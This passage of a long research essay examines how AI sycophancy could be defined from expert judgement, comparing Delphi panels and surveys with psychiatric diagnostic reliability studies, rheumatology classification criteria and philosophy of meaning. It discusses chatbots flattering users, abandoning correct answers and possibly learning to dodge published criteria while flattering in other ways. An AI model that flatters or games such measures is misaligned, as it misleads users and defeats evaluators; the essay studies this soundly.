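Agreement can rise between rounds without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 70 of 100 experts accept a statement and 30 reject it. Seven of the supporters and 12 of the opponents drop out before the next round. Now 63 of the remaining 81 (78%) accept the statement, so it passes a 75% threshold that it failed before.

The 19% dropout in this example is realistic. *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (Brookes, Macefield and colleagues, 2016) reports that between 11% and 26% of participants dropped out between rounds, and cites earlier research suggesting that people with minority opinions are more likely to leave. In the AI risk study, 21% of the panel didn't finish. CATALISE kept nearly everyone, so dropout can explain little of its agreement. Organisers can check whether dropout removed minority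 opinions by comparing the first-round answers of those who stayed with the answers of those who left.

The trials by Brookes and colleagues give some of the best evidence on how feedback affects people who stay in a Delphi study. To choose which outcomes or information mattered most in three kinds of surgery, patients and health professionals rated each item from 1 to 9, then rated the items again after seeing average scores or percentages from the first round. The trials randomly assigned them to see figures for their own group only (patients or professionals) or for both groups separately. The table shows how often patients and professionals then agreed on whether to keep an item.

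| Type of surgery | Saw their own group's ratings | Saw both groups' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer | 65% | 74% |
| Breast reconstruction | 82% | 94% |
| Oesophageal cancer | 65% | 78% |

Seeing the other group's figures brought the groups closer in all three trials. Participants received no reasons with these figures, so other panellists' arguments can't explain the difference. In the colorectal trial, patients had given "passing blood" an average score of 7 and professionals 5. Of the patients who then saw only other patients' scores, 79% rated it essential, compared with 55% of those who also saw the professionals' scores. The item needed 70% to stay on the patients' list, so it met the threshold only among patients who hadn't seen the professionals' scores.

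The patients who lowered their ratings may not have been giving in to pressure, since someone who learns that surgeons consider a symptom less important may reasonably suspect that the surgeons know something. People also didn't always move towards the other group. Professionals rated the number of lymph nodes removed higher than patients did, yet only 56% of patients who saw the professionals' scores called it essential, against 74% of those who didn't. With only 42 and 44 patients in the two patient groups, some of these differences will be due to chance.

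*The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) compared feedback containing only experts' reasons with feedback containing both reasons and statistics in a working Delphi study. As Brookes and colleagues summarise the result, experts changed their opinions about as much with either kind of feedback, but those who saw only reasons ended up agreeing less. This suggests that reasons made people reconsider, while statistics gave them a common point to move towards. A panel shown both will look more united than one shown only reasons, even if the reasons are the same.

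Convergence is welcome if the answer is right, which forecasting studies can check. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, had groups forecast economic and political events with different kinds of feedback. *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a blog summary of research on the method, describes a comparison in which people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often, but became more accurate when they did. People who received only statistics, or who answered again without feedback, didn't improve in this way. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites a 1974 experiment by Best that also found a Delphi group more accurate with reasons and statistics than with statistics alone.

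Anonymity doesn't remove the influence of the majority. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports an experiment in which participants saw only a summary of the group's answers and had every reason to answer truthfully. They still influenced one another substantially, even on questions of pure logic, where an answer's popularity doesn't affect whether it is correct. The groups' performance depended strongly on how tricky the question was.

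A panel that defines sycophancy has no correct answer to check against, so accuracy studies offer only indirect support for showing experts each other's reasons. Researchers could test whether reasons clarify the definition or only encourage conformity by randomly assigning experts to see reasons, statistics or both, then asking outsiders to apply the resulting definitions to new transcripts. If outsiders classified the transcripts more consistently using the definition that came from reasons, the discussion would have made the definition clearer. If reasons only raised agreement within the panel, conformity would be the more likely explanation. Specialists may be harder to sway than the public, since earlier research cited by Brookes and colleagues links greater expertise to smaller changes of opinion.

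### Choosing between the two methods

A Delphi study takes more work than a single survey, for both participants and organisers. The AI risk panel answered questionnaires over three months, and the CATALISE moderators had to read the comments on every statement and decide how to reword it. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, notes that a panel may lose interest if consensus takes too long. The CATALISE organisers thought group discussion gets harder with more than 40 or 50 participants. A team with little money that mainly wants to know how a large field uses a word should probably run a single survey.

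A single survey also keeps the experts' judgements independent of one another. In a Delphi study, only the first-round judgements are independent, so agreement statistics from later rounds mean something different. The sycophancy survey's single-rater reliability, recalculated with the original signs, was 0.33. If every expert had then seen the average ratings and moved halfway towards them, the averages would have stayed the same, but the variance between experts would have fallen to a quarter of its original value and the reliability would have risen to about 0.67, without anyone hearing an argument. A Delphi study should therefore publish its first-round ratings, and readers should use those when they compare it with a survey.

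A survey without comments can't distinguish a considered opinion from a mistake. In a second round, the respondents who rated correcting a user's error as sycophantic would have seen that their answers were unusual, and many would presumably have changed them. This is the best argument for using a Delphi study on a label like sycophancy, and such a study needs only one extra round. Comments could also reveal that two experts had imagined different users, but *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* reports that organisers often don't analyse comments systematically. A survey team could get some of the same benefit by asking for a one-sentence reason with each rating.

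A Delphi procedure can increase or reduce the influence of minority views. A lone expert with a good argument can persuade the others, which is impossible in a single survey. But if the organisers show only pooled results, the largest group sets the figure everyone sees. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for medical trials, points out that pooled feedback hides differences between groups, and that the final list then depends on how many people the organisers recruited from each group. Brookes and colleagues recommend showing every group's ratings separately. For scheming, that would mean showing safety researchers and their critics each other's ratings, with reasons, instead of one average.

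Rewording a statement can also hide a minority view. Suppose 60 of 100 experts count omitting criticism as sycophancy. The moderators might replace "omits criticism" with "omits criticism that the user explicitly asked for", and 90 experts might accept it. The panel would then have agreed on an easier case, and the final list would leave out the original dispute. If the experts still split 60 to 40 on the original statement after reading each other's reasons, the organisers should report the split and the best arguments on each side.

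## What medicine learned from defining diagnoses by expert judgement

Doctors have long used expert judgement to decide the boundaries of diseases, and the panels on children's language and gaming disorder are recent examples. Psychiatrists have measured how well this works since the middle of the twentieth century, because most mental disorders have no blood test or scan. A diagnosis of schizophrenia, like a finding of sycophancy, therefore depends on how somebody interprets behaviour.

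Around 1960, hospital statistics suggested that schizophrenia was about 50% more common in the United States than in England and Wales. The rate of first admissions for manic-depressive psychosis was nine times as high in England and Wales as in the United States. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, an early review of the problem, pointed out that a true difference in schizophrenia rates would be an important clue to the causes of the illness. But psychiatrists in the two countries might have been giving different diagnoses to similar patients.

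Kendell and colleagues (1971) tested this by showing films of diagnostic interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. Because everyone watched the same interviews, differences in diagnosis could not come from differences in the patients or the questions they were asked. In the most often quoted disagreement, 69% of the American psychiatrists diagnosed a patient with schizophrenia, compared with 2% of the British. The American concept of schizophrenia was much broader. It included part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness, and substantial parts of what they called manic illness, neurosis and personality disorder.

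The British figure also means that 98% of the British audience agreed that this patient did not have schizophrenia. If the organisers had shown the film only in Britain, they would have found near-perfect agreement and had no reason to doubt it. Differences in training within a country may matter too. In *Differences in Usage of Diagnostic Labels amongst Psychiatrists in the British Isles*, Copeland, Cooper and colleagues (1971) used three filmed interviews to compare psychiatrists from different British training centres.

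### Explicit criteria

For two decades before the films, starting in 1949, studies had found that two psychiatrists' agreement on a diagnosis hardly exceeded chance, according to *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*. The American Psychiatric Association's manual at the time, DSM-II, didn't help much because its descriptions of disorders were general and often vague. Spitzer, who later led the work on its successor, DSM-III, recalled that a small group at Washington University in St. Louis filled the gap in the 1970s with specific criteria for 15 disorders. These became known as the Feighner criteria, after the first author of the paper that presented them. Researchers expanded them into a longer set, which was the source of many of the criteria in DSM-III, published in 1980.

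DSM-III replaced the descriptions with rules. According to INHN's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of the American Psychiatric Association*, a reproduction of the criteria by a network of historians of psychiatric drugs, a diagnosis of schizophrenia required at least one symptom from a list, such as a delusion whose content is "patently absurd". It also required a decline from an earlier level of functioning and signs of illness for at least six months. The six-month rule alone excluded many people whom American psychiatrists had been calling schizophrenic, such as those who broke down briefly and recovered. Clinicians still had to decide whether a belief was patently absurd, but they could now disagree about that one item without disagreeing about the whole concept.

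Diagnostic agreement appeared to improve greatly. In a 1974 reanalysis of earlier studies, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.57 for schizophrenia and 0.41 for mood disorders. In the DSM-III field trials, the figures were 0.81 and 0.83.

The Feighner criteria also show that explicit rules don't by themselves make a diagnosis valid. Washington University in St. Louis' *Feighner Criteria for Psychiatric Diagnosis* lists homosexuality among the conditions they defined. Psychiatrists could probably have agreed closely on who met that definition, but their agreement would have shown that they could recognise gay people, not that being gay is an illness.

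Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, two of the psychiatrists behind the criteria, knew that agreement was not enough. In 1970 they set out five kinds of evidence for a diagnosis. It should have a clear clinical description. Laboratory studies should find something that patients with the diagnosis have in common. The criteria should exclude people with other illnesses. Follow-up studies should show that patients have a similar course, because a group in which some recover completely and others decline for life may contain two illnesses. Finally, the disorder should be more common among patients' close relatives.

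When Robins and Guze applied this scheme to schizophrenia, they found that patients with a good prognosis differed from those with a poor one in their later course and in the illnesses that ran in their families. They concluded that the first group had a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. Psychiatrists who looked only at symptoms might have gone on agreeing that both groups had schizophrenia, and a vote among them could not have produced this finding because the relevant facts were not in the interviews.

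### The DSM-5 field trials

The most careful test of whether clinicians agree on psychiatric diagnoses came with the fifth edition of the DSM. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes how 279 clinicians interviewed 2,246 patients at 11 centres. More than 86% of the patients had two interviews, between four hours and two weeks apart. The organisers assigned the two clinicians at random and did not tell them about earlier diagnoses. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way, then used a computerised checklist to record which criteria each patient met. They had received only the kind of training that any clinician could get once the manual was published.

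*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports reasonably precise results for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children. The table shows some of the adult results.

| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Kappa at individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
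| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | −0.04, 0.19 |

Major depression is one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, and its kappa was also 0.28 in children. At the Houston clinic, about 36% of patients had the diagnosis, and kappa was 0.25. The chance that the second clinician would diagnose depression was therefore about 52% if the first had done so and 27% if the first had not. For post-traumatic stress disorder at the same site, the corresponding figures were 82% and 13%.

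The committee had left the criteria for depression unchanged from the previous edition, so new wording can't be the cause. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, calls the figure "obviously a problem" and attributes it to the breadth of the category, which covers both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. A diagnosis requires five of nine symptoms, at least one of which must be low mood or loss of interest, so two patients may share only one symptom.

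Regier and colleagues also point out that many patients had several disorders at once. One clinician might record depression, an alcohol problem, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, while another decided that post-traumatic stress accounted for all the symptoms. They would agree on that diagnosis and disagree on the other three, even if they had noticed the same symptoms. A panel that had to label chatbot replies as sycophantic, deceptive or both could easily have the same problem, since agreement on one label may depend on which others are available.

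The results for bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder show that reliability depends on more than the definition. Every site used the same criteria, but kappa for bipolar disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. The difference must have come from the patients, clinicians or local habits.

### What counts as acceptable agreement

Before the results were in, members of the DSM-5 team wrote that a kappa above 0.8 would be almost miraculous and that values between 0.2 and 0.4 would be acceptable. Veterans of DSM-III objected that they had required more than 0.7 for "good" agreement and had reached 0.66 overall when two clinicians saw the same patient separately. They thought anything below 0.6 was a cause for concern.

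The final report on the trials called values of 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". By these standards, 14 of the 23 diagnoses were good or better, but only major neurocognitive disorder was good by the DSM-III standard.

The DSM-5 team persuasively questioned the older figures. In the DSM-III trials, clinicians chose which patients to assess, and the organisers trusted them to make their diagnoses independently. Both practices tend to raise agreement. The samples were also often tiny, and four diagnoses with a perfect kappa of 1.00 had three cases or fewer each. The fall in kappa for schizophrenia from 0.81 to 0.46 therefore doesn't show that psychiatrists got worse at recognising it.

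Their other argument, that the rest of medicine does no better, is weaker. They cited a study in which doctors who examined children's skin infections reached a kappa of about 0.4, but the doctors who ran that study had called their own result poor. Even if low agreement is normal, that doesn't make it acceptable when the diagnosis decides who receives a drug. A kappa of 0.3 might be tolerable for a first screening that a second doctor will check, but much too low for selecting patients for a trial. The agreement needed on a label such as sycophancy also depends on how the label will be used.

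### The same cases in 19 countries

*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, July 2026) is the medical study closest in form to the sycophancy survey. Its participants were 1,038 doctors who worked in adult psychiatry in Europe and South America. Each received up to two of nine written cases and chose from 30 diagnoses in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's previous classification. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.48. Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

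The average conceals two very different kinds of case.

| Diagnosis intended by the survey team | Doctors' commonest answers |
|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | Bipolar disorder 94% |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder | Obsessive–compulsive disorder 92% |
| Schizophrenia (first case) | Obsessive–compulsive disorder 41%, schizophrenia 37% |
| Schizophrenia (second case) | Personality disorder 45%, schizophrenia 43% |
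| Schizophrenia (third case) | Schizophrenia 54%, bipolar disorder 25% |
| Schizotypal disorder | Schizotypal disorder 38%, autism spectrum disorder 21%, schizophrenia 13% |

Nearly all the doctors surveyed recognised obsessive–compulsive disorder in a typical case, but it was also their most common answer for a case that the survey team regarded as schizophrenia. Agreement on clear examples is evidently weak evidence of where doctors place the boundary of a diagnosis. The early review of filmed and written cases had also found that agreement was highest for the most typical patients. Likewise, if a panel agrees that an AI is being sycophantic when it abandons a correct answer, that agreement may not help to settle whether leaving out criticism is sycophantic too.

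Boberg and colleagues think some doctors focused on striking obsessions and gave too little weight to signs of psychosis, although ICD-10 gives schizophrenia precedence when both are present. That is plausible, and the clustering of answers rules out pure guesswork. But each doctor saw at most two cases, so the data are weak evidence on whether the same doctors consistently favour one reading. The instructions also didn't tell doctors to apply the ICD-10 criteria systematically, so the survey measures how doctors diagnose when they have criteria available, not how well the criteria work when people follow them.

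Experience made no significant difference. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for those still in training.

Boberg and colleagues also report that the doctors were 66% "accurate", meaning that they matched the diagnoses chosen by the team and confirmed by senior colleagues. In the second schizophrenia case, most of the specialists disagreed with this smaller group of specialists. The team's explicit use of the official rules is a reason to prefer its answer, but the team describes its diagnoses as points of comparison, not the final truth.

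### Vignettes for finding faulty wording

When the World Health Organization drafted ICD-11, it used vignettes more modestly and productively, to test whether clinicians could use definitions it had already proposed. It recruited an international network of clinicians, gave some the old guidelines and others the new ones, and compared the diagnoses they made from the same vignettes.

*The classification of feeding and eating disorders in the ICD-11* describes one of these studies. The working group on eating disorders picked eight changes between the old and new guidelines and wrote vignettes, based on real patients, to test each one. A second group of specialists checked that the vignettes showed what their writers intended. More than 2,000 clinicians then took part in five languages. They chose a diagnosis and recorded which of its essential features they thought were present.

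This last step lets researchers trace an error to a particular phrase. Suppose a vignette describes someone who loses control while eating but eats only an ordinary amount. ICD-11 allows a diagnosis of binge eating disorder here, because it doesn't require an unusually large quantity. If clinicians miss the diagnosis and record that no binge took place, the definition of a binge needs rewriting. If they record binges but think there were too few for a diagnosis, the problem is in the rule about frequency. A single vote on whether the patient has the disorder would not distinguish these two errors.

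For all the eating disorders tested, clinicians chose the intended diagnosis more often with the new guidelines. *Prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11* reports a related study in which 1,738 clinicians from 76 countries could accurately distinguish the new category of prolonged grief disorder from normal grief in vignettes. This is encouraging for a label such as sycophancy, because comforting replies, like grief, are normal in some amounts and circumstances, and the definition has to identify when they are excessive.

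These studies test whether a text conveys what its writers intended. If the working group had drawn the boundary of prolonged grief in the wrong place, clear wording would have led clinicians to make the same mistake. Once AI researchers have a draft definition of sycophancy, they could still use the method to find out which phrases mislead the people who apply it.

### The same behaviour in another context

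Vignettes can also show that a definition omits something its users consider essential. DSM-IV defined conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children and adolescents, by a list of antisocial acts such as fighting, stealing and running away. The accompanying text said that the diagnosis applies only if the behaviour comes from a dysfunction within the young person and isn't simply a reaction to bad surroundings, but the criteria did not include this restriction.

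In 2002, Jerome Wakefield, Kathleen Pottick and Stuart Kirk tested whether the official criteria for diagnosing a disorder in young people with antisocial behaviour matched clinical judgement. They gave vignettes about young people who met the criteria to psychology and social work graduate students with clinical experience. One version described only the behaviour, another added signs of an internal dysfunction, and a third presented the behaviour as a response to a threatening environment. The students tended to judge that a disorder was present in the second version and absent in the third, although the behaviour met the criteria in both.

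A checklist of acts would have given the same diagnosis each time. Two clinicians who followed it would have agreed with each other but contradicted their own considered opinion. The result shows that the criteria failed to capture the concept they were meant to help clinicians apply. It doesn't prove that the students' opinion was correct, because they had presumably learned the theory of disorder expressed in the text of DSM-IV.

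The one-sentence descriptions in the sycophancy survey resemble the version that described only the behaviour. If adding the user's circumstances to the description of omitted feedback separated the ratings just as clearly, the definition would have to mention the user's needs, and the average rating of the one-sentence description could not serve as the boundary.

### Validity and utility

By the end of the twentieth century, few psychiatric diagnoses had passed all of Robins and Guze's tests, but doctors could hardly stop using the rest. In 2003, Robert Kendell, who had led the study of filmed interviews, and Assen Jablensky argued that people had been confusing the validity of a diagnosis with its usefulness.

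They reserved "valid" for categories with a real boundary, which a diagnosis can show in two ways. The first is a zone of rarity between the disorder and its neighbours, meaning that intermediate cases are much less common than clear cases on either side. If depression and normal sadness were separated in this way, a graph of symptom severity in the population would have two humps with a dip between them. The second is a more fundamental defining feature, such as an abnormal gene or a particular kind of tissue damage. Down syndrome is valid in this sense because an extra copy of chromosome 21 defines it, even though the people who have it vary.

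A diagnosis has utility if it gives doctors useful information, especially about how the patient is likely to fare and which treatments may help. Kendell and Jablensky thought that most psychiatric diagnoses had not been shown to be valid in their strict sense, but that many were useful. Schizophrenia has no proven natural boundary, but diagnosing it still helps doctors predict how a patient will fare and choose drugs. Utility also comes in degrees and depends on the purpose. The same category may help a doctor plan treatment but be of no use to a geneticist.

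Kendell and Jablensky's standard of validity is stricter than the one in psychological testing, because it requires a natural boundary. Some psychiatrists would call a diagnosis valid because it predicts the course of an illness, but Kendell and Jablensky would count that as utility. The choice of word matters little as long as people don't treat evidence that a diagnosis is useful as proof that it has a natural boundary, or the reverse. The ICD-11 studies avoided this confusion because the World Health Organization openly made clinical utility one of its main aims.

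The distinction is useful for studying sycophancy because researchers can look for a zone of rarity. They could measure how far the praise in several thousand replies exceeds what the work deserves and plot the results. Two humps with few replies between them would suggest a natural boundary between tact and flattery. A single smooth slope seems more likely, and then no survey could discover a boundary because the behaviour would not have one. Researchers would have to choose a cut-off and judge it by its utility, for instance by whether replies above it lead users to make worse decisions.

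Expert opinion about whether a category is useful also needs checking. The gaming disorder panel, for example, rated symptoms for prognostic value, but only a study of outcomes can show whether such ratings are right.

### Scoring patients with arthritis

Rheumatology offers the best case for building a definition from expert judgement. In rheumatoid arthritis, the immune system attacks the joints. Early treatment can prevent permanent damage, but in the first weeks the disease is hard to distinguish from forms of arthritis that go away on their own. Researchers needed a common rule for deciding which patients with early disease to include in their studies. American and European rheumatologists published one in 2010, based on two kinds of evidence.

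Work on one definition of rheumatoid arthritis began with a search through the records of 3,115 patients with early arthritis for features that predicted whether a doctor would start methotrexate, a standard drug for the disease, within a year. *Rheumatologist's expertise in estimating risk of developing rheumatoid arthritis*, a 2026 study, describes methotrexate use as a proxy for rheumatologists' expertise. This proxy has an important advantage over a questionnaire because the doctors were deciding whether to give a real patient a drug with serious side effects, and most of them had no part in writing the definition.

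A panel of 24 specialists then ranked "paper patients", written cases with the details of real people, by how likely each was to develop persistent or destructive arthritis. The members discussed their differences and made a long series of choices between pairs of hypothetical patients. Software converted these choices into weights. For example, if the panel thinks that a patient with two swollen finger joints and a weakly positive antibody test is at greater risk than one with five swollen finger joints and no antibodies, the weights must satisfy

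few small joints + weak antibodies > several small joints + no antibodies

The published points do, since 2 + 2 is more than 3 + 0. With enough of these choices, every weight can be set to within a narrow range. Making these choices is easier for the experts than stating directly how many points an antibody test is worth, and the software can detect choices that contradict one another.

The resulting rule applies to people with at least one swollen joint that another disease doesn't explain better. They can score up to ten points, and those with six or more are classified as having rheumatoid arthritis. The table shows the scores for two invented patients.

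| Feature | Patient A | Points | Patient B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joints affected | Five small joints | 3 | Five small joints | 3 |
| Antibodies | Weakly positive | 2 | Weakly positive | 2 |
| Blood tests for inflammation | Normal | 0 | Normal | 0 |
| Duration | Eight weeks | 1 | Four weeks | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | | 5 |

Under the rule, patient A has rheumatoid arthritis and patient B does not, though B will qualify in two weeks if nothing changes. The cut-off is a convention, and nobody thinks the disease begins on the day a patient reaches it. But everyone can see where the cut-off is, so another team can move it to five and report what happens.

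The sycophancy survey has no comparable step. Its averages show that the experts consider flattery more sycophantic than deferential language, but not how to classify a reply that contains some deference, a little flattery and one honest criticism. Rheumatologists had to deal with such combinations because they occur in patients, and they occur in transcripts too.

*Performance of the 2010 Classification Criteria for Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Sakellariou, Scirè and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that again used doctors' prescribing as the standard. About 80% of the patients who received methotrexate met the criteria, but so did about 40% of those who did not. This is one reason rheumatologists distinguish classification criteria, which select similar patients for research, from individual diagnosis, in which a doctor can consider anything relevant.

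Prescribing also becomes a less independent standard once doctors use the criteria. A doctor who has learned the 2010 rule may start methotrexate because a patient scores six. In later studies, the rule will then predict methotrexate partly because it led doctors to prescribe it. Joint damage on X-rays is a more independent standard, although early treatment will prevent some of the damage that the criteria should predict.

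### Lupus and the circular test

In 2019 the same American and European organisations published criteria for lupus, an immune disease that can affect the skin, joints, kidneys and many other organs. A patient must first have had a positive test for antinuclear antibodies, which attack the contents of the body's own cells. Other findings count for two to ten points each, and a patient meets the criteria with ten or more points if at least one finding is clinical. Inflamed joints count for six, a low white blood cell count for three and fever for two, so a patient with all three has 11. Certain kinds of kidney damage seen in a biopsy count for ten by themselves.

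Researchers test such criteria by measuring their sensitivity, the share of people with lupus whom the criteria include, and their specificity, the share of people without lupus whom the criteria exclude. An abstract in *Proceedings of the 25th European Paediatric Rheumatology Congress (PReS 2018)* gives results for a draft of the criteria in 500 patients and 500 controls. The final version did slightly worse in a separate group of patients, which is unsurprising because the developers had not adjusted it to fit that group.

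Two later studies applied the criteria to children: *Validation and optimization of classification criteria for childhood-onset systemic lupus erythematosus*, in China, and *Evaluation of the classification performance and cost-effectiveness of classification criteria in children*, from January 2026.

| Test of the 2019 criteria | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 500 patients and 500 controls | 98% | 97% |
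| Final version, separate patients | 96% | 93% |
| Children in China | 95% | 98% |
| Children, 2026 study | 84% | 89% |

The results of the two studies of children differed even more for an older set of lupus criteria, from 2012, which had a specificity of 96% in the Chinese study and 74% in the other. Any criteria will show lower specificity when the controls have illnesses that closely resemble lupus, and doctors at different hospitals may also have different standards for the diagnosis.

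The second possibility points to a problem with every row of the table. To calculate sensitivity, researchers have to know who really has lupus. No single test can establish this, so they use specialists' diagnoses. The criteria, which specialists also developed, therefore pass if they reproduce specialists' judgement.

Testing a diagnostic rule against specialists' diagnoses can favour a rule that copies their mistakes over one that is always right. Suppose 100 of 200 patients have lupus, and the specialists recognise 90 of them and make no other mistakes. A perfect rule would identify all 100, but ten of those would be counted as false positives among the 110 people the specialists consider free of lupus. The rule's measured specificity would therefore be 100/110, or 91%. A rule that repeated the specialists' ten mistakes would score 100% on both sensitivity and specificity.

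Larger studies don't remove the circularity. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the European League against rheumatism/American College of Rheumatology-2019*, pooled research on three sets of lupus criteria, but included only studies that used clinical diagnosis as the reference. Pooling therefore only makes the estimate of agreement with specialists more precise.

The figures are still useful, because a rule that matches careful specialists 95% of the time lets a hospital without such specialists select nearly the same patients and lets researchers compare trials from different countries. That is most of what researchers need from a convention. Rheumatologists can also partly avoid the circularity, because lupus has consequences, such as kidney failure, that don't depend on how anyone uses the word. If patients who meet the criteria lose kidney function much more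 often than similar patients who don't, the category is useful in Kendell and Jablensky's sense.

A sycophancy benchmark that agrees with expert labels on 95% of transcripts would have the first kind of support but not the second. It would be a cheap and consistent substitute for the experts, but it would also miss whatever they had overlooked.

### Patients and models

AI researchers could copy much of the arthritis method. The nearest equivalent of prescribing methotrexate is a consequential decision that somebody made about a model's behaviour before anyone asked for a definition. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. A collection of such interventions, with the transcripts that prompted them, would show which behaviours developers consider bad enough to correct. Specialists could then rank whole conversations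 and choose between pairs, and the researchers could publish the weights and the cut-off. Developers have commercial motives that rheumatologists mostly lack, so their decisions would probably under-represent faults that users enjoy.

Robins and Guze's tests also have rough equivalents for AI behaviour. Separation from other disorders would mean distinguishing sycophancy from politeness or ignorance. Measurements inside a model could replace laboratory findings, though researchers may find a pattern for whatever groups they define. For family history, researchers could check whether models trained from a common starting model share several kinds of sycophancy or only one. These comparisons would provide evidence about whether the behaviours belong together, which the 106 researchers' ratings could not.

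The comparison with medicine is limited because AI models change faster than diseases. Rheumatoid arthritis is the same disease in 2026 as it was in 2010, so doctors have had 16 years to test one set of criteria. Companies replace their models within months, and a new training method may separate behaviours that used to occur together or create a form of flattery that no existing vignette describes. A definition based on how faults cluster in today's models could be out of date before anyone finished validating it. Arthritis also doesn't change in response to published criteria, but developers can train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on them. A chatbot might stop using the phrases that earn points and flatter its users in other ways.

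Models have a great advantage over patients as research subjects because an experimenter can run them again. In the DSM-5 trials, nobody could tell whether two clinicians disagreed because they judged differently or because the patient had told them different things. With a chatbot, a team can show two experts the same transcript, then show each a different reply to the same prompt, and compare how much they disagree in each case. It can also change only the user's stated opinion in a conversation. It can even train a model to flatter and check whether the model also begins to abandon correct answers, whereas a doctor could not give a healthy person lupus to see which symptoms follow.

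These experiments need a model that stays available, but companies retire their commercial models, and outsiders usually cannot inspect or retrain them even while they are on sale. A team that wants its definition to be testable in five years should include models whose files anyone can download and keep, and save the full transcripts from the rest.

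## Whether expert judgement can settle what a category is

People with arthritis usually leave it to doctors to say what arthritis is. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who has had the disease for years and now believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints. The patient accepts this rather than replying that he uses the word in his own way, because he had always meant by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it.

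Hilary Putnam gave the best-known account of how speakers defer to experts about what a word refers to in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell them apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. If "sycophancy" works like "elm", a journalist who writes about sycophantic chatbots means whatever specialists mean by the word, and a survey of specialists is a good way to find out where it applies.

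Another argument for deferring to experts is practical and doesn't assume that they have any special insight. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. The vote revealed nothing new about Pluto, but textbooks and catalogues needed a single list of planets. Laboratories that publish sycophancy scores could also use a single list of sycophantic behaviours. But such a vote doesn't bind anyone. Many planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet because they classify bodies by their geology rather than their orbits.

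### When a whole profession is wrong

On Putnam's account, experts don't decide what gold is. When Archimedes called a piece of metal gold, he meant that it was the same stuff as other gold, whatever that stuff turned out to be. A metal with a different atomic structure might have passed every test the Greeks had. Archimedes and every goldsmith who agreed with him would then have been wrong to call it gold.

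Chemists deserve deference about gold because their tests detect what samples of gold have in common. Sycophantic replies may not have anything comparable in common. Putnam also discussed jade, a word that covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike but have different chemical compositions. Since researchers can steer a model's agreement and its praise separately, sycophancy may be more like jade than gold. If so, the word could still be useful, as "jade" is to jewellers, but findings about agreement might not apply to praise.

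Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden apply a similar idea to measurement in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They hold that a test validly measures an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Borsboom and his co-authors object to Cronbach and Meehl's approach because correlations can't make a test valid if nothing real causes the scores.

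By this standard, a sycophancy benchmark is valid only if something in the model, such as a tendency to shift towards what the user wants to hear, raises the score. Experts can't create such a tendency by agreeing on a definition. An experimenter can look for it by changing only the user's stated opinion and checking whether the model's answer shifts to match. If agreeing with users and praising them turn out to have different causes, a combined score would not measure a single attribute, but separate scores might still be valid.

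The standard excludes some measures that social scientists value. An index of socioeconomic status, for example, combines income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's score on the index, but no underlying "status" caused the pay rise. The index still helps predict health and school results. A combined sycophancy score could be useful in the same way.

### Disputes that facts don't end

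Borsboom and his co-authors treat the existence of an attribute as a factual question. W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes about words continue even when everyone knows the facts. His examples included art, social justice and democracy. People use each of these words to praise an achievement with several parts, and those who weigh the parts differently apply the word to different things. One person may value democracy mainly because a majority can remove a government, and another because ordinary citizens take part in politics continuously. They could agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about how democratic it is.

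"Sycophantic" is a criticism, so it doesn't strictly fit Gallie's description, but its opposite, being a good adviser, does. A good adviser is honest and kind, and leaves people free to make their own choices. When a model doesn't mention the weak ending of a short story, an editor may think it has failed the writer, while a therapist may think it has judged the moment well. They could agree about the story, the writer's mood and the likely effect of the reply, and still disagree about whether the reply was good. A survey would show how many respondents think like the editor, but that number wouldn't give the therapist a reason to change their mind.

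Researchers shouldn't assume every disagreement is of this kind. Some members of the sycophancy panel had probably misread the scale, and others may have imagined different users. A survey team could give experts the full conversation and evidence of what happened to the user afterwards. If the experts still disagreed, and cited candour or kindness to explain their answers, Gallie's explanation would be much more plausible.

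### Definitions with a job to do

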